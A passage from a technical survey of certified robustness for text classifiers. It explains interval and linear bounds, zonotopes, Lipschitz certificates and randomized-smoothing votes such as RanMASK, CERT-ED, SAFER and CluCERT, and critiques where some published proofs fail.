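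| LSTM | augmented | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| LSTM | certified | 64.7% | 63.0% |

Certified training improved both the networks and the bounds. The higher accuracy under attack does not depend on intervals, since the attack uses only the network's outputs.

Certification was also much faster than attacking. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds with the convolutional network, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over 3 hours. But each pass through the data during training took two to four times as long as usual.

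The main drawback was a fall in clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. The certified convolutional network scored only 86% even on its training reviews, less than the ordinary network scored on unseen reviews. Making the certified network deeper or wider did not help, but Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds or better optimisation might.

The certified network's remaining failures were easier to anticipate, because they usually occurred on reviews it had classified with low confidence before the attack. It had given the correct label more than 70% confidence in only 14% of its failures, compared with 92% of the ordinary network's.

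Jia and colleagues found similar results on SNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A certified network that combines word vectors by adding them reached 75.0% accuracy under attack and 72.7% certified accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 79%, compared with 83% after ordinary training. An attention-based network reached 73.7% under attack and 72.4% certified, so intervals can work with a small amount of attention if they are used in training.

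Huang and colleagues used a similar loss with the simplex, raising the weight on the worst case to 0.75. On AG News with up to two typos, certified training raised robust accuracy from 65.1% to 87.1%, and clean accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 87.6%. They also found that counter-fitted word vectors let interval bounds certify more sentences, even for ordinary networks. Closer synonyms make a smaller simplex, so the bounds start out tighter.

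### Why depth and attention loosen the bounds

Interval bounds can lose the dependencies between units at every layer, and the next layer then starts from intervals that are already too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the next adds them to get 2*x*₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval bounds give −2 to 2 for both *y*₁ and *y*₂, so they give −4 to 4 for the sum.

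Two layers have doubled the interval's width. If a network repeated the first layer's calculation 20 times, the final interval would be 1,024 times too wide.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw the same effect in image classifiers when they split the verification across two processors. To save communication, they used intervals for some of the middle layers and a tighter method elsewhere. This moved the final bounds by up to 5.6 for a network with two split sections and by up to 792 for one with three.

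Recurrent networks have a similar problem even when they have few layers, because they apply the same calculation once per word. Jia and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the LSTM's lower score. Long chains of calculation can still be certified in some cases. A specially trained LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on an artificial task that required remembering the first word of a sequence of up to ten.

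Attention loosens the bounds further in two ways. It multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the text, but intervals treat them as independent. Its softmax weights must also add up to 1, a constraint that separate intervals cannot express. Suppose an attention layer averages two values that are both exactly 5, with weights computed from two scores that each lie between 0 and 1. The average is always 5. But each weight can range from 0.27 to 0.73, so intervals allow both weights to be low or both to be high, and give a range of about 2.7 to 7.3.

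### Keeping the connections with linear bounds

A tighter verifier can store two linear functions of the input for each unit instead of two numbers. One function is always below the unit's value and the other is always above it. When two units depend on the same word, their functions use the same variables, so the word's opposite effects on them can cancel.

The ReLU function has a bend, so the verifier has to enclose it between straight lines. If its input *d* lies between *ℓ* and *h*, with *ℓ* below zero and *h* above it, then

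*αd* ≤ ReLU(*d*) ≤ *h*(*d* − *ℓ*) / (*h* − *ℓ*),

for any slope *α* between 0 and 1.

In the earlier example, let *d* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which lies between −0.2 and 0.7. The second term, ReLU(1 − *d*), equals 1 − *d* because 1 − *d* is never negative. With a lower line of slope 1, the score is at least *d* + (1 − *d*) = 1.0, well above the threshold of 0.5. The upper line gives a maximum of 1.2. Both bounds are exact.

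With a slope of *α* = 0, the lower bound on the score would be 1 − *d*, which can be as low as 0.3, no better than the interval bound. A common rule is to use a slope of 1 when *h* is larger than −*ℓ*, as it is here, and 0 when it is smaller. Other verifiers use gradient methods to improve the slope for each unit.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, extended linear bounds to attention. For a product *qk*, where *q* is at least *q*_min and *k* is at least *k*_min, they use the fact that (*q* − *q*_min)(*k* − *k*_min) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives

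*qk* ≥ *k*_min · *q* + *q*_min · *k* − *q*_min · *k*_min.

The right-hand side is linear in *q* and *k*, so the verifier can pass it on to later layers. A similar argument gives an upper bound.

Shi and colleagues tested transformers with one, two and three layers, using 256 numbers per position in the attention layers and 512 in the others. They let the vector of one word move up to a distance *ε* in any direction, rather than choosing replacements from a list of synonyms, and looked for the largest *ε* they could certify. Such a certificate covers a substitution only if the new word's vector lies within *ε* of the original.

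For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary and found the nearest one that changed the label, which puts an upper limit on the true radius. These are the averages for ten Yelp reviews of at most 32 words, using ordinary straight-line distance:

| Layers | Certified with intervals | Certified with linear bounds | Nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
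| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The interval radius fell by a factor of about 1,400 with the second layer and 300 with the third. The linear bounds did far better but also weakened with depth, from 48% of the upper limit to 7%. The distance to the nearest label-changing word hardly changed, so most of the decline probably came from the bounds rather than the networks.

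Tracing linear bounds back through attention is slow because every position depends on every other. Shi and colleagues passed the bounds forward through the attention layers and traced them backward through the rest. On networks with hidden sizes reduced to a quarter, this took about 25 seconds, while tracing everything backward took 140 to 180 seconds. The certified radii were almost identical. They left out large pretrained models such as BERT, which they judged too hard to verify tightly.

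### Zonotopes

A zonotope is another way to keep track of shared inputs. The verifier writes each quantity as a central value plus multiples of unknown numbers between −1 and 1. In the earlier example, *x*₁ becomes 0.9 + 0.3*a* and *x*₂ becomes 0.65 + 0.15*b*, so their difference is 0.25 + 0.3*a* − 0.15*b*. Any later unit that uses *x*₁ contains the same *a*, so the *a* terms can cancel.

A ReLU adds a new unknown for the error of its straight-line approximation. With the standard approximation, the example's score is between 0.84 and 1.2, which is a little looser than the linear bounds but still enough to certify the text.

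*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepT, a transformer verifier built on this idea. An ordinary zonotope limits each unknown separately, while DeepT's can also limit the total size of a change to a word's vector, as the radius in Shi and colleagues' experiments does. DeepT's certified radii were on average 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method.

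*Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022), a paper on exact transformer verification, singles out two more techniques that DeepT uses. DeepT reduces the number of unknowns, which would otherwise grow with each layer, and it adds the constraint that softmax weights sum to 1. In the earlier example of two values that are both 5, that constraint would restore the exact answer.

Bonaert and colleagues also used real synonym lists to certify transformers on long texts where every word could change. They estimate that checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long as certification. This speedup is much smaller than the size of the IMDB sets might suggest, so the certified sets must have been small enough that an exhaustive check was slow but feasible.

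Later work tightened the bounds on individual operations. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derived bounds for softmax that certified more cases than the existing linear ones, including on a transformer trained on film reviews.

### How large a transformer can be

In 2026, Liu and colleagues certified transformers with up to six layers and 512 numbers per position. They also certified TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT with four layers and 312 numbers per position. Like Shi and colleagues, they let one word's vector move within a radius.

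They improved the bound on products. The inequality that Shi and colleagues used is exact when *q* or *k* is at its minimum, but a matching one is exact when either is at its maximum:

*qk* ≥ *k*_max · *q* + *q*_max · *k* − *q*_max · *k*_max.

For instance, if both numbers lie between 0 and 1, the bound from the minimums is always 0. The bound from the maximums is *q* + *k* − 1, which is better when both numbers are close to 1 and worse when both are close to 0. Liu and colleagues tried a quick rule for choosing between the two bounds and a slower optimisation that blends them separately for each product.

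The slower method certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as those from Shi and colleagues' method on the six-layer networks, and up to about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT. It made little difference on one-layer networks, which had less accumulated error to remove. The table gives the average time in seconds, on two graphics processors, to find the largest certifiable radius for an SST sentence.

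| Network | Shi and colleagues' bound | Quick rule | Optimised blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |

The optimised blend took about 16 minutes per sentence on six layers. That may be acceptable for checking a few important texts, but it is too slow for every message a service receives.

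Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a ball around a word's vector may contain few real words. A larger certified radius is good evidence that the bounds are tighter, but the larger ball may not contain any more usable synonyms. They suggest combining their verifier with methods that define a region around actual rewordings.

The six-layer network has about nine million weights, not counting its word vectors, while current language models have billions. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes solvers and abstract interpretation (the family of methods that includes intervals and zonotopes) as still applicable only to small networks, but argues that verifying individual properties of models with billions of parameters may become feasible.

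Memory is one obstacle, because the verifier has to store the coefficients of its linear bounds as well as the network's weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 gigabytes to bound a batch of inputs for a network with one very wide hidden layer, although the network's weights took up only 4 gigabytes. Splitting the work between two processors halved the memory on each. For networks with several layers, splitting only the weights kept the bounds unchanged and saved 34–39% of peak memory. They tested fully connected networks and image classifiers. More memory would let a verifier handle larger models, but the bounds would still loosen with depth.

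### Insertions, deletions and other edits

All of these methods assume that each word stays in its place. If someone inserts a word at the start of a text, every later word shifts by one position, and the box for each position would also have to include the preceding word's vector. The network may also receive a different number of inputs.

*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) introduces a small language for describing wider sets of edits. Each rule has a pattern to match, a list of replacements and a limit on how often it may apply. One rule might replace "nice" with "enjoyable" or "pleasant", and another might swap two neighbouring vowels. If each may apply at most once, "This house is nice" has six versions, including "This huose is pleasant". A rule that deletes one common word turns "They are at school"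 into "They at school" or "They are school".

Zhang and colleagues divide the rules into two groups during training. They use intervals for edits that preserve length, such as synonym swaps, and search for damaging examples of the others, such as deletions. The resulting loss may be higher or lower than the true worst case, so it cannot serve as a certificate. They therefore measured robustness by checking every version, which limited the evaluation to sets small enough to enumerate.

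In 2021, the same three researchers introduced ARC, a verifier that does cover such edits for LSTMs. An LSTM's memory state summarizes the words it has read so far, so ARC can keep one box of possible states for each position and number of edits used, and extend these boxes word by word. With up to two deletions, for example, it needs only three boxes at each position, for zero, one and two deletions.

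Transformers have no such running state, since each position can draw directly on many others. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) calls ARC the only verifier for arbitrary sets of edits and notes that the transformer verifiers of Shi and Bonaert handled only substitutions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that ARC can handle only a few changes, even for LSTMs.

### Limiting the effect of each edit

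Abad Rocamora and colleagues took a different approach for convolutional networks that read text character by character. They computed a Lipschitz constant *G*, which is a limit on how much one edit can change the margin anywhere. An edit may insert, delete or replace any character. If a text has margin *m*, then

certified radius = *m* / *G*, rounded down.

For example, a margin of 2.4 and a constant of 1 give a certified radius of two edits. The verifier has to compute the margin only for the original text, so one ordinary model run is enough.

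Abad Rocamora and colleagues find *G* by bounding the effect of an edit at each stage and multiplying the bounds. Inserting or deleting a character adds or removes one vector, and replacing a character swaps one vector for another. The first factor is therefore the length of the longest character vector or the greatest distance between two character vectors, whichever is larger.

A convolutional layer then uses each vector once for every position in its window. To get the layer's factor, we take the most that the weights at each position can stretch a vector and add these amounts together. ReLU cannot increase the difference between two inputs, so it does not increase the bound. The network sums its results over the whole text before computing the label scores, so texts of different lengths can be compared.

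These factors multiply, so three layers with a factor of 5 each would give 125, and few margins would be large enough to certify even one edit. The solution is again to train the model for certification. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that the method divides each layer's output by that layer's constant during training, which keeps the constant of the whole network at or below 1.

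On AG News, the method certified 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two. Across four datasets, verification was 10,000 to 10 million times faster than with earlier methods.

These percentages are far below the 87.1% robust accuracy that Huang and colleagues reached with up to two typos on the same dataset, but the perturbation sets are very different. Huang and colleagues allowed replacing each character with only one neighbouring key, while Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed inserting, deleting or replacing any character. The constant probably also explains part of the gap, because it has to hold for the most sensitive possible text and is therefore too conservative for most others. Abad Rocamora and colleagues can reduce the constant somewhat by calculating its factor for the character vectors separately for each text.

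## Certifying a majority vote over random changes

Bound propagation needs a network's weights, and its bounds loosen as the network gets deeper. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it works with BERT and with larger models. To label a text, it makes many randomly altered copies, runs the existing model (the base classifier) on each and returns the label with the most votes.

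Label *c*'s share of the vote, *p*_c(*x*), is the probability that the base classifier gives *c* to a randomly altered copy of *x*. If an attacker turns *x* into *x′* by changing a few words, and the random alterations often remove those words, many copies of *x′* are identical to copies of *x*. The base classifier gives identical copies the same label, so the shares for *x* and *x′* cannot differ by much. If the winning label's lead at *x* is too large for the largest possible change in the shares to overturn, that label also wins at *x′*.

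The guarantee applies only to the vote. The base classifier may still change its label on an individual rewrite, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to deploy the vote and run the model many times for every text. The base classifier usually also needs training on altered copies, which look very different from ordinary text.

Nobody can compute the shares exactly for a long text, because even a 231-word review has 2²³¹ possible copies under random deletion. The verifier therefore draws a sample of copies and uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical method, to find a value that the true share almost certainly exceeds. If 3,800 of 4,000 copies get the label "positive", the true share is above 94% with 95% confidence. The number of samples depends on the precision and confidence the user wants, not on the size of the perturbation set, so a few thousand runs can be enough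 even when the set is too large to enumerate. Verifiers usually draw one batch to choose the winning label and a separate batch to estimate its share, because reusing the first batch would bias the estimate upwards.

The certificate applies to the exact share of randomly changed copies that receive each label, but a deployed system estimates those shares from a sample. On a rewritten text, the right label may lead only narrowly, so a vote of 1,000 copies could pick a wrong label by chance. Abstaining on close votes avoids most of these errors.

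### Masking all but a few words

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, introduced RanMASK. This method keeps a random selection of words in each copy of the text and replaces the others with the marker BERT's training uses for hidden words.

Suppose a text has *n* words, each copy keeps *k* of them, and an attacker changes *d*. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose the kept words, and C(*n* − *d*, *k*) of them avoid every changed word. Those copies are the same for the original and the altered text. The remaining copies may get any label at all, so no label's share can move by more than

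Δ = 1 − C(*n* − *d*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

In a task with two labels, the winner at the original text also wins at the altered one if its share minus Δ is still above one half. For a 24-word text with five words kept, the limits are:

| Words changed | Largest shift Δ | Share the winner needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | above 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.38 | above 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.52 | above 1.02, which is impossible |

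So this vote can certify at most two changes, even if it is unanimous. Keeping fewer words raises the maximum. If each copy kept only one word, a unanimous vote could certify 11 changes, but the base classifier would have to judge each copy from that word alone. A unanimous vote could not certify even one change if each copy kept 12 words.

The proof makes no assumption about the new words, which may be synonyms, misspellings or nonsense, so the defender does not have to guess which synonym list an attacker will use. But the perturbation set also includes swaps that should change the label, such as replacing "excellent" with "terrible".

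Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK on 1,000 texts per dataset, using 5,000 masked copies of each text to certify it at 95% confidence. The base classifier was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. On AG News, with 90% of the words masked, the vote was 91.1% accurate and its median certified radius was five words. On the two-label version of SST, the median radius reached two words only with 70% or 80% of the words masked, which lowered accuracy to 83.3% or 81.4%, from 92.4% with 30% masked. With 90% masked, training failed and accuracy was 49.6%. A sentence may contain only one word that expresses sentiment, such as "love", and masking 90% of the words hides it in nine out of ten copies.

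### A correction factor that breaks the proof

These radii depend on a correction that Zeng and colleagues made to the masking bound. The uncorrected bound subtracts all of Δ, as if every copy containing a changed word had originally voted for the winner. Some of those copies may have voted for another label, so changing them cannot take votes from the winner. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract *β*Δ, where *β* is the winner's share of the vote among copies that keep at least one of the changed words.

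This version of the bound is valid if *β* refers to the words the attacker changes, which the verifier does not know in advance. Zeng and colleagues averaged *β* over randomly chosen places, found that the average was very close to the winner's overall share *p*, and used *p* instead. The condition for certification then becomes *p*(1 − Δ) > 0.5. For two changes in the 24-word example, the winner needs a share of 0.81 instead of 0.88.

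The substitution fails because an attacker does not choose places at random. Suppose a favourable 24-word review contains the words "superb" and "moving", and each copy again keeps five words. The base classifier labels as "positive" the 38% of copies that keep at least one of these words and 73% of the other copies, for a total of 83%. The corrected formula gives 0.83 × 0.62, or about 0.52, so it certifies two changes. Now an attacker misspells both words, and the base classifier labels every copy that contains a misspelling "negative". The positive share falls to 0.73 × 0.62, or 45%, and the vote changes.

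Zeng and colleagues explain the SST results by saying that sentiment often depends on a few particular words, and texts like that are exactly the ones on which this can happen. A sound version could estimate *β* separately for every possible set of places and use the largest value. Two changes in 24 words give only 276 pairs, but the number of sets grows quickly with the radius. The alternative is to set *β* to 1, which restores the full Δ.

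The error in the published radii is probably small. For a 40-word news article with four words kept, soundly certifying five changes requires a share of 0.93, while the corrected formula requires 0.87. At most shares, the two conditions give radii that are the same or differ by one word.

### Deleting words at random

Masked copies keep every word in its place, so inserting a single word invalidates a masking certificate, as it does interval bounds. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) deletes words instead of masking them. The remaining words close the gaps, so texts of different lengths can produce identical copies.

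The vote deletes each word independently with probability *p*. Suppose an attacker replaces *r* words. With probability *p*^*r*, a copy loses all of them, and what remains comes from words that both texts share. The share of any label can therefore move by at most 1 − *p*^*r*. In the worst case the top label loses this much and the runner-up gains it. If their shares at the original text are *t* and *s*, the top label still wins if

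*t* − *s* > 2(1 − *p*^*r*).

Solving for *r* gives

certified radius = log_*p* [(2 + *s* − *t*) / 2], rounded down.

CERT-ED proves that substitutions are the worst case, so the same radius covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. With *p* = 0.9, *t* = 0.95 and *s* = 0.05, the expression in brackets is 0.55, its logarithm to base 0.9 is 5.67, and the radius is five edits. A unanimous vote would make the expression 0.5 and the radius six, which is the largest radius possible without a higher deletion rate.

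The radius can be much larger if the attacker can only add words, because the verifier then has to cover only the texts obtained by removing words from the one it received. If *r* words were added, a fraction *p*^*r* of the received text's copies lose all of them, and these copies have the same distribution as copies of the text without the added words. The top label must win among them if its lead among all copies is greater than 1 − *p*^*r*. With the same shares as before, this allows 21 added words. If the attacker can only delete words, the radius is six.

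Huang and colleagues tested CERT-ED with RoBERTa as the base classifier on five datasets, including LUN and SatNews, which are collections for detecting unreliable and satirical news. They used 1,000 copies to choose each label and another 4,000 to estimate the radius at 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
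|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

At a deletion rate of 90%, six is the highest radius the formula allows, so the votes on a typical email or LUN article must have been almost unanimous. The IMDB reviews have about as many words as the emails, but their median radius was only two. With two labels, that puts the winner's estimated share of the votes on a typical review between 69% and 77%. Spam tends to have many suspicious words, any few of which can be enough to identify it, while the verdict of a film review may depend on a single adjective.

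Higher deletion rates increase the radius until the copies contain too little to classify. At a 99% deletion rate, an average email has about two words left. The median radius for spam rose to 25 edits, and accuracy fell to 84.2%. For IMDB, the median radius rose to six edits, and accuracy fell to 68.0%.

The vote also helps against attacks that make more changes than the certificate covers. With 90% deletion, it labelled 54.0% of IMDB reviews correctly under TextFooler, compared with 8.0% for RoBERTa alone. Huang and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if it ran for more than ten minutes, so an attacker with more time might succeed more often.

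A fixed deletion rate suits some lengths better than others. At 90%, a 460-word text keeps 46 words on average and a 40-word text keeps four. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues make the rate rise with length so that longer texts keep roughly the same number of words. If *k* is that number and |*x*| is the length, the rate is

*ψ*(*x*) = max(*p*_min, 1 − *k*/|*x*|).

The minimum rate *p*_min prevents short texts from getting a radius of zero. If *k* is 23, the 460-word text has a deletion rate of 95%, and a unanimous vote can certify 13 edits instead of six.

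The proof becomes harder because an insertion or deletion changes the text's length and therefore its deletion rate. The same shortened copy can then be more likely to come from one text than from the other. The verifier computes the least favourable way the votes could be distributed among copies of different lengths. It does this for every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions at a given radius, and increases the radius until some combination could overturn the result.

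A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and tunes the number of kept words for each group. Compared with fixed-rate deletion and masking, the two versions raised the mean certified radius by over 50% on average across four datasets. They also raised the median number of texts inside the certified region by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Accuracy was at most two percentage points lower.

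### Why arbitrary edits limit the vote

Suppose someone wants a certificate for as many edits as the text has words. Even a unanimous vote needs *p*^*n* to be at least one half, so the deletion rate must be at least

*p* = 2^(−1/*n*).

The average number of words left in a copy is then at most *n*(1 − 2^(−1/*n*)), which is 0.68 for a 24-word sentence and approaches ln 2 (about 0.69) as the text gets longer. At that maximum, half the copies are empty. The base classifier cannot tell one text's empty copies from another's. If it labels them all "positive", the label "negative" cannot get more than half the votes for any review.

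A better proof could not avoid this, because changing every word can turn a text into any other text of the same length. A classifier certified against all such changes would have to give all those texts the same label.

The limit is milder when the certificate covers edits to only a fraction *c* of the words. A long text can then keep only about 0.69/*c* words on average. That is about seven words if a tenth of the text may be edited and about three if a quarter may be, whether the text has 200 words or 2,000. Masking has nearly the same limit, with at most six words kept for a tenth and two for a quarter.

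Real rewordings often need this many edits. Independent translations in the HyTER experiments were on average five to eight edits from the closest stored version of a 24-word sentence. A vote would have to work from about three words per copy to certify five edits, and about two to certify eight. The limit is even more severe for short messages. Turning "Are you a robot?" into "Am I speaking with a person?" takes five edits, more than the original question's four words.

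### How fixed synonym lists avoid the limit

*SAFER* can certify texts in which every word may change at once. It avoids the 0.69-word limit by restricting each word to a fixed list of synonyms, which lets copies of two texts match even where the texts differ.

The method uses two lists for each word. The attacker's list contains the permitted synonyms, whose vectors must have a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) of at least 0.8 with the original word's vector. The sampling list is usually longer and contains up to 100 of the nearest words that can be reached by following chains of synonyms from the original word. To make each copy for the vote, the method replaces every word with a random word from its sampling list.

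If an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the copies draw from the synonym's sampling list instead. Let *q*ᵢ be the fraction of the sampling list at place *i* that the two lists share, for the least favourable synonym. The copies can match at that place with probability *q*ᵢ, and at every place with the product of these probabilities. No label's share can therefore shift by more than

1 − *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

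The top label must lead the runner-up by more than twice this amount. If each list shares 99 of its 100 words, the product falls to one half after 69 words, and then even a unanimous vote is not enough. The method can therefore certify a long review only if most of its words have identical lists.

Many words have identical lists. If a chain of synonyms reaches no more than 100 words, they all have the same sampling list. Replacing one with another doesn't change the distribution of copies, so these swaps cause no loss, however many there are. The loss comes from larger groups, where nearby words have lists that only partly overlap.

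Longer sampling lists overlap more but contain more words with a different meaning. With a convolutional network on IMDB, *SAFER* reports:

| Longest sampling list | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

On the same synonym lists, the two interval methods from 2019 certified 79.7% and 78.7% of the reviews. The main advantage of *SAFER* is that it also works with BERT, with which it certified 87.4%. On Amazon product reviews, *SAFER* certified only 24.9%, but the interval methods certified only 14.0% and 12.4%. A second theorem in the paper shows that, for any given vote shares, some base classifier reaches the worst case, so a better bound would need more information about the model.

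The certificate covers only swaps from these lists. Zeng and colleagues consider this restriction unrealistic because defenders do not control which synonyms attackers use. TextFooler can choose from 50 candidates for a word, and BERT-Attack generates new ones for each sentence.

Two other methods for synonym swaps, WordDP and CISS, use different sources of randomness. WordDP uses differential privacy, a way of limiting how much one record can affect a random result. If changing one word can multiply or divide the probability of any result by at most e^*ε*, then *r* changes can do so by at most e^(*rε*), so the top label still wins if its share is more than e^(2*rε*) times the runner-up's. CISS uses interval bounds to compute an upper limit on how far synonym swaps can move a text's internal vector, then smooths the model by adding random noise to that vector, which makes the vote stable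 over that distance.

### Shuffling, noise and the dispute over Text-CRS

In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) aimed to cover four operations: synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. They represent a text as a list of word vectors and a separate record of word order, and choose a kind of randomness for each operation.

For substitutions, the method picks close synonyms more often than distant ones. For reordering, it shuffles the words, either within groups or across the whole text. For deletions, it shuffles the whole text and replaces random word vectors with zeros. For insertions, it shuffles the text and adds Gaussian noise to every word vector.

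Zhang and colleagues certified 500 texts from each dataset, with 100,000 copies per text and 99.9% confidence. With BERT on IMDB and the lowest noise level, their method's certified accuracy was 89.6% for substitution, compared with 86.4% for SAFER and 84.8% for CISS. Their method reached 92.2% for reordering, 90.8% for insertion and 91.4% for deletion. These figures are hard to interpret without a radius, because certified accuracy declined as the radius grew and then dropped abruptly to zero.

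In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues argue that Text-CRS's insertion and deletion certificates cover no arbitrary edits for texts longer than two words. Text-CRS measures reordering by adding up how far each word moves. Its formula multiplies the size of the shuffled group by the top label's lead, so the radius cannot exceed the number of words. But deleting the first word of a 24-word text moves the other 23 words forward by one place and the resulting gap back by 23, for a total of 46, which is above the maximum radius of 24. *AdaptDel* repeats the criticism.

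The arithmetic is correct, but the mechanism can support a stronger claim than the formula gives. For insertions and deletions, the vote shuffles the entire text. This makes every order equally likely, whatever the original order, so reordering the input cannot affect the vote. The reordering radius could therefore be unlimited, and the verifier would only have to consider the changes to the vectors, which answers the objection for deletions.

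The objection still partly holds for insertions, because the Gaussian noise certifies only a limited movement of the word vectors. By Huang and colleagues' calculation, the reported limits are smaller than the greatest distance between two word vectors, so an inserted word can fall outside the certificate if its vector is far from the one it displaces. The complete shuffle also discards word order, so the vote gives the same result for "good, not bad" and "bad, not good".

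### Votes by large language models

A company that uses a language model through an online service usually cannot train it on masked or shortened text. It can instead repair each copy before the model labels it. In an earlier method, SelfDenoise, the language model fills in the masked words itself. The masking proof still holds as long as the model receives only the masked copy, because the repair is then part of the base classifier.

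In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) seek a repair that needs less computation and gives a larger certified radius. They first ask a language model to shorten the text to its most important words. They then make 1,000 copies, masking some of these words and filling the gaps with synonyms from WordNet and similar sources. They convert the copies to vectors, sort them into clusters and keep only the largest cluster. GPT-3.5 labels the copies in that cluster.

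The table gives the average certified radii that Wang and colleagues report, measured in words. GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics problems whose labels are the final numerical answers.

| Method | SST | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clusters | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

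The mathematics result is suspicious. The stated perturbation set allows any word to replace any other, so a radius of one includes changing "three apples" to "four apples". A model that solves both versions correctly cannot have a valid certificate at that radius.

The shortening step leaves a gap in CluCERT's proof. CluCERT counts changed words in the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text before the language model shortens it. One new word may change how the model ranks the other words and therefore which ones it keeps. A single edit to a 40-word article could then change several words in its ten-word summary, and a certificate for two changes to the summary would not cover that edit. Masking the full text before shortening each masked copy would close the gap, because shortening would then be part of the base classifier.

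The synonyms also cause a problem for the masking proof, which requires copies of the original and altered texts to be identical whenever they hide the changed words. In Wang and colleagues' example, the method fills each gap with a substitute for the hidden word. If an attacker has changed that word, the substitute probably changes too, so the copies differ. *SAFER* accounts for this by measuring how much the sampling lists overlap, but CluCERT's bound has no term for that overlap.

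Clustering can make a close vote look unanimous. Suppose 51% of the copies form a cluster that the model labels "positive" and 49% form one that it labels "negative". The filter keeps the larger cluster, so every remaining vote is positive. If the attacker's changes move 2% of the copies into the other cluster, every remaining vote becomes negative. The masking bound limits how much the full vote can change, so it doesn't apply to the filtered vote. The confidence interval assumes independent samples, but whether the filter keeps a copy depends on the other copies.

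CluCERT also reduces Δ by multiplying it by *γ*, which its proof defines as the worst-case chance that a copy's label changes when the copy keeps a changed word. If the model is deterministic, *γ* is 1 whenever even one such copy can change its label. In practice, Wang and colleagues set *γ* to the winner's share, assuming that the winner does about as well among copies that keep a changed word as among the rest. The same substitution fails for RanMASK. With more than two labels, the winner's share also doesn't limit how many votes a rival can gain.

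CluCERT's radii are therefore estimates of robustness and not certificates. The method may still be a useful defence. With the open model Vicuna on SST, the TextBugger attack succeeded against 41.3% of texts under CluCERT, compared with 52.3% under RanMASK. Wang and colleagues estimate that CluCERT is 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise.

Smoothing can cover an image and a text together if it masks words and adds pixel noise independently. Suppose the masked copies of two texts match with probability 0.62, and the noisy copies of two images match with probability at least 0.90. Both parts then match with probability at least 0.62 × 0.90, or about 0.56, so no label's share of the vote can change by more than about 0.44. The two kinds of change share one budget, so covering larger pixel changes leaves less room for word changes.

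A chatbot's answers can't be counted directly as votes, because two generated answers rarely match word for word. An outside classifier can label them instead. For the disclosure rule, it would read the chatbot's reply to each altered copy of the user's question and decide whether the chatbot admits to being a machine. The chatbot and the outside classifier together act as the base classifier, so the masking and deletion proofs apply without change. But if the outside classifier wrongly accepts an evasive reply, the certificate guarantees only that the vote repeats the mistake. And even when the majority label is "admits it", the chatbot may not admit it in many of the replies, so the system has to send the user a reply that the outside classifier has accepted rather than generate a new one.

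## Merging or enclosing whole-sentence paraphrases

A user who wants to know whether a chatbot is human might type "Aren't you a chatbot?" or "Am i texting to a real human?" No substitution list can turn one question into the other, because it only replaces words in place. Edit distance can measure the difference, but these short questions are several edits apart, more than a useful vote can certify. No one can list all the restructured versions in advance, either. The HyTER networks contained hundreds of billions of versions of a sentence and still left out many that other translators wrote.

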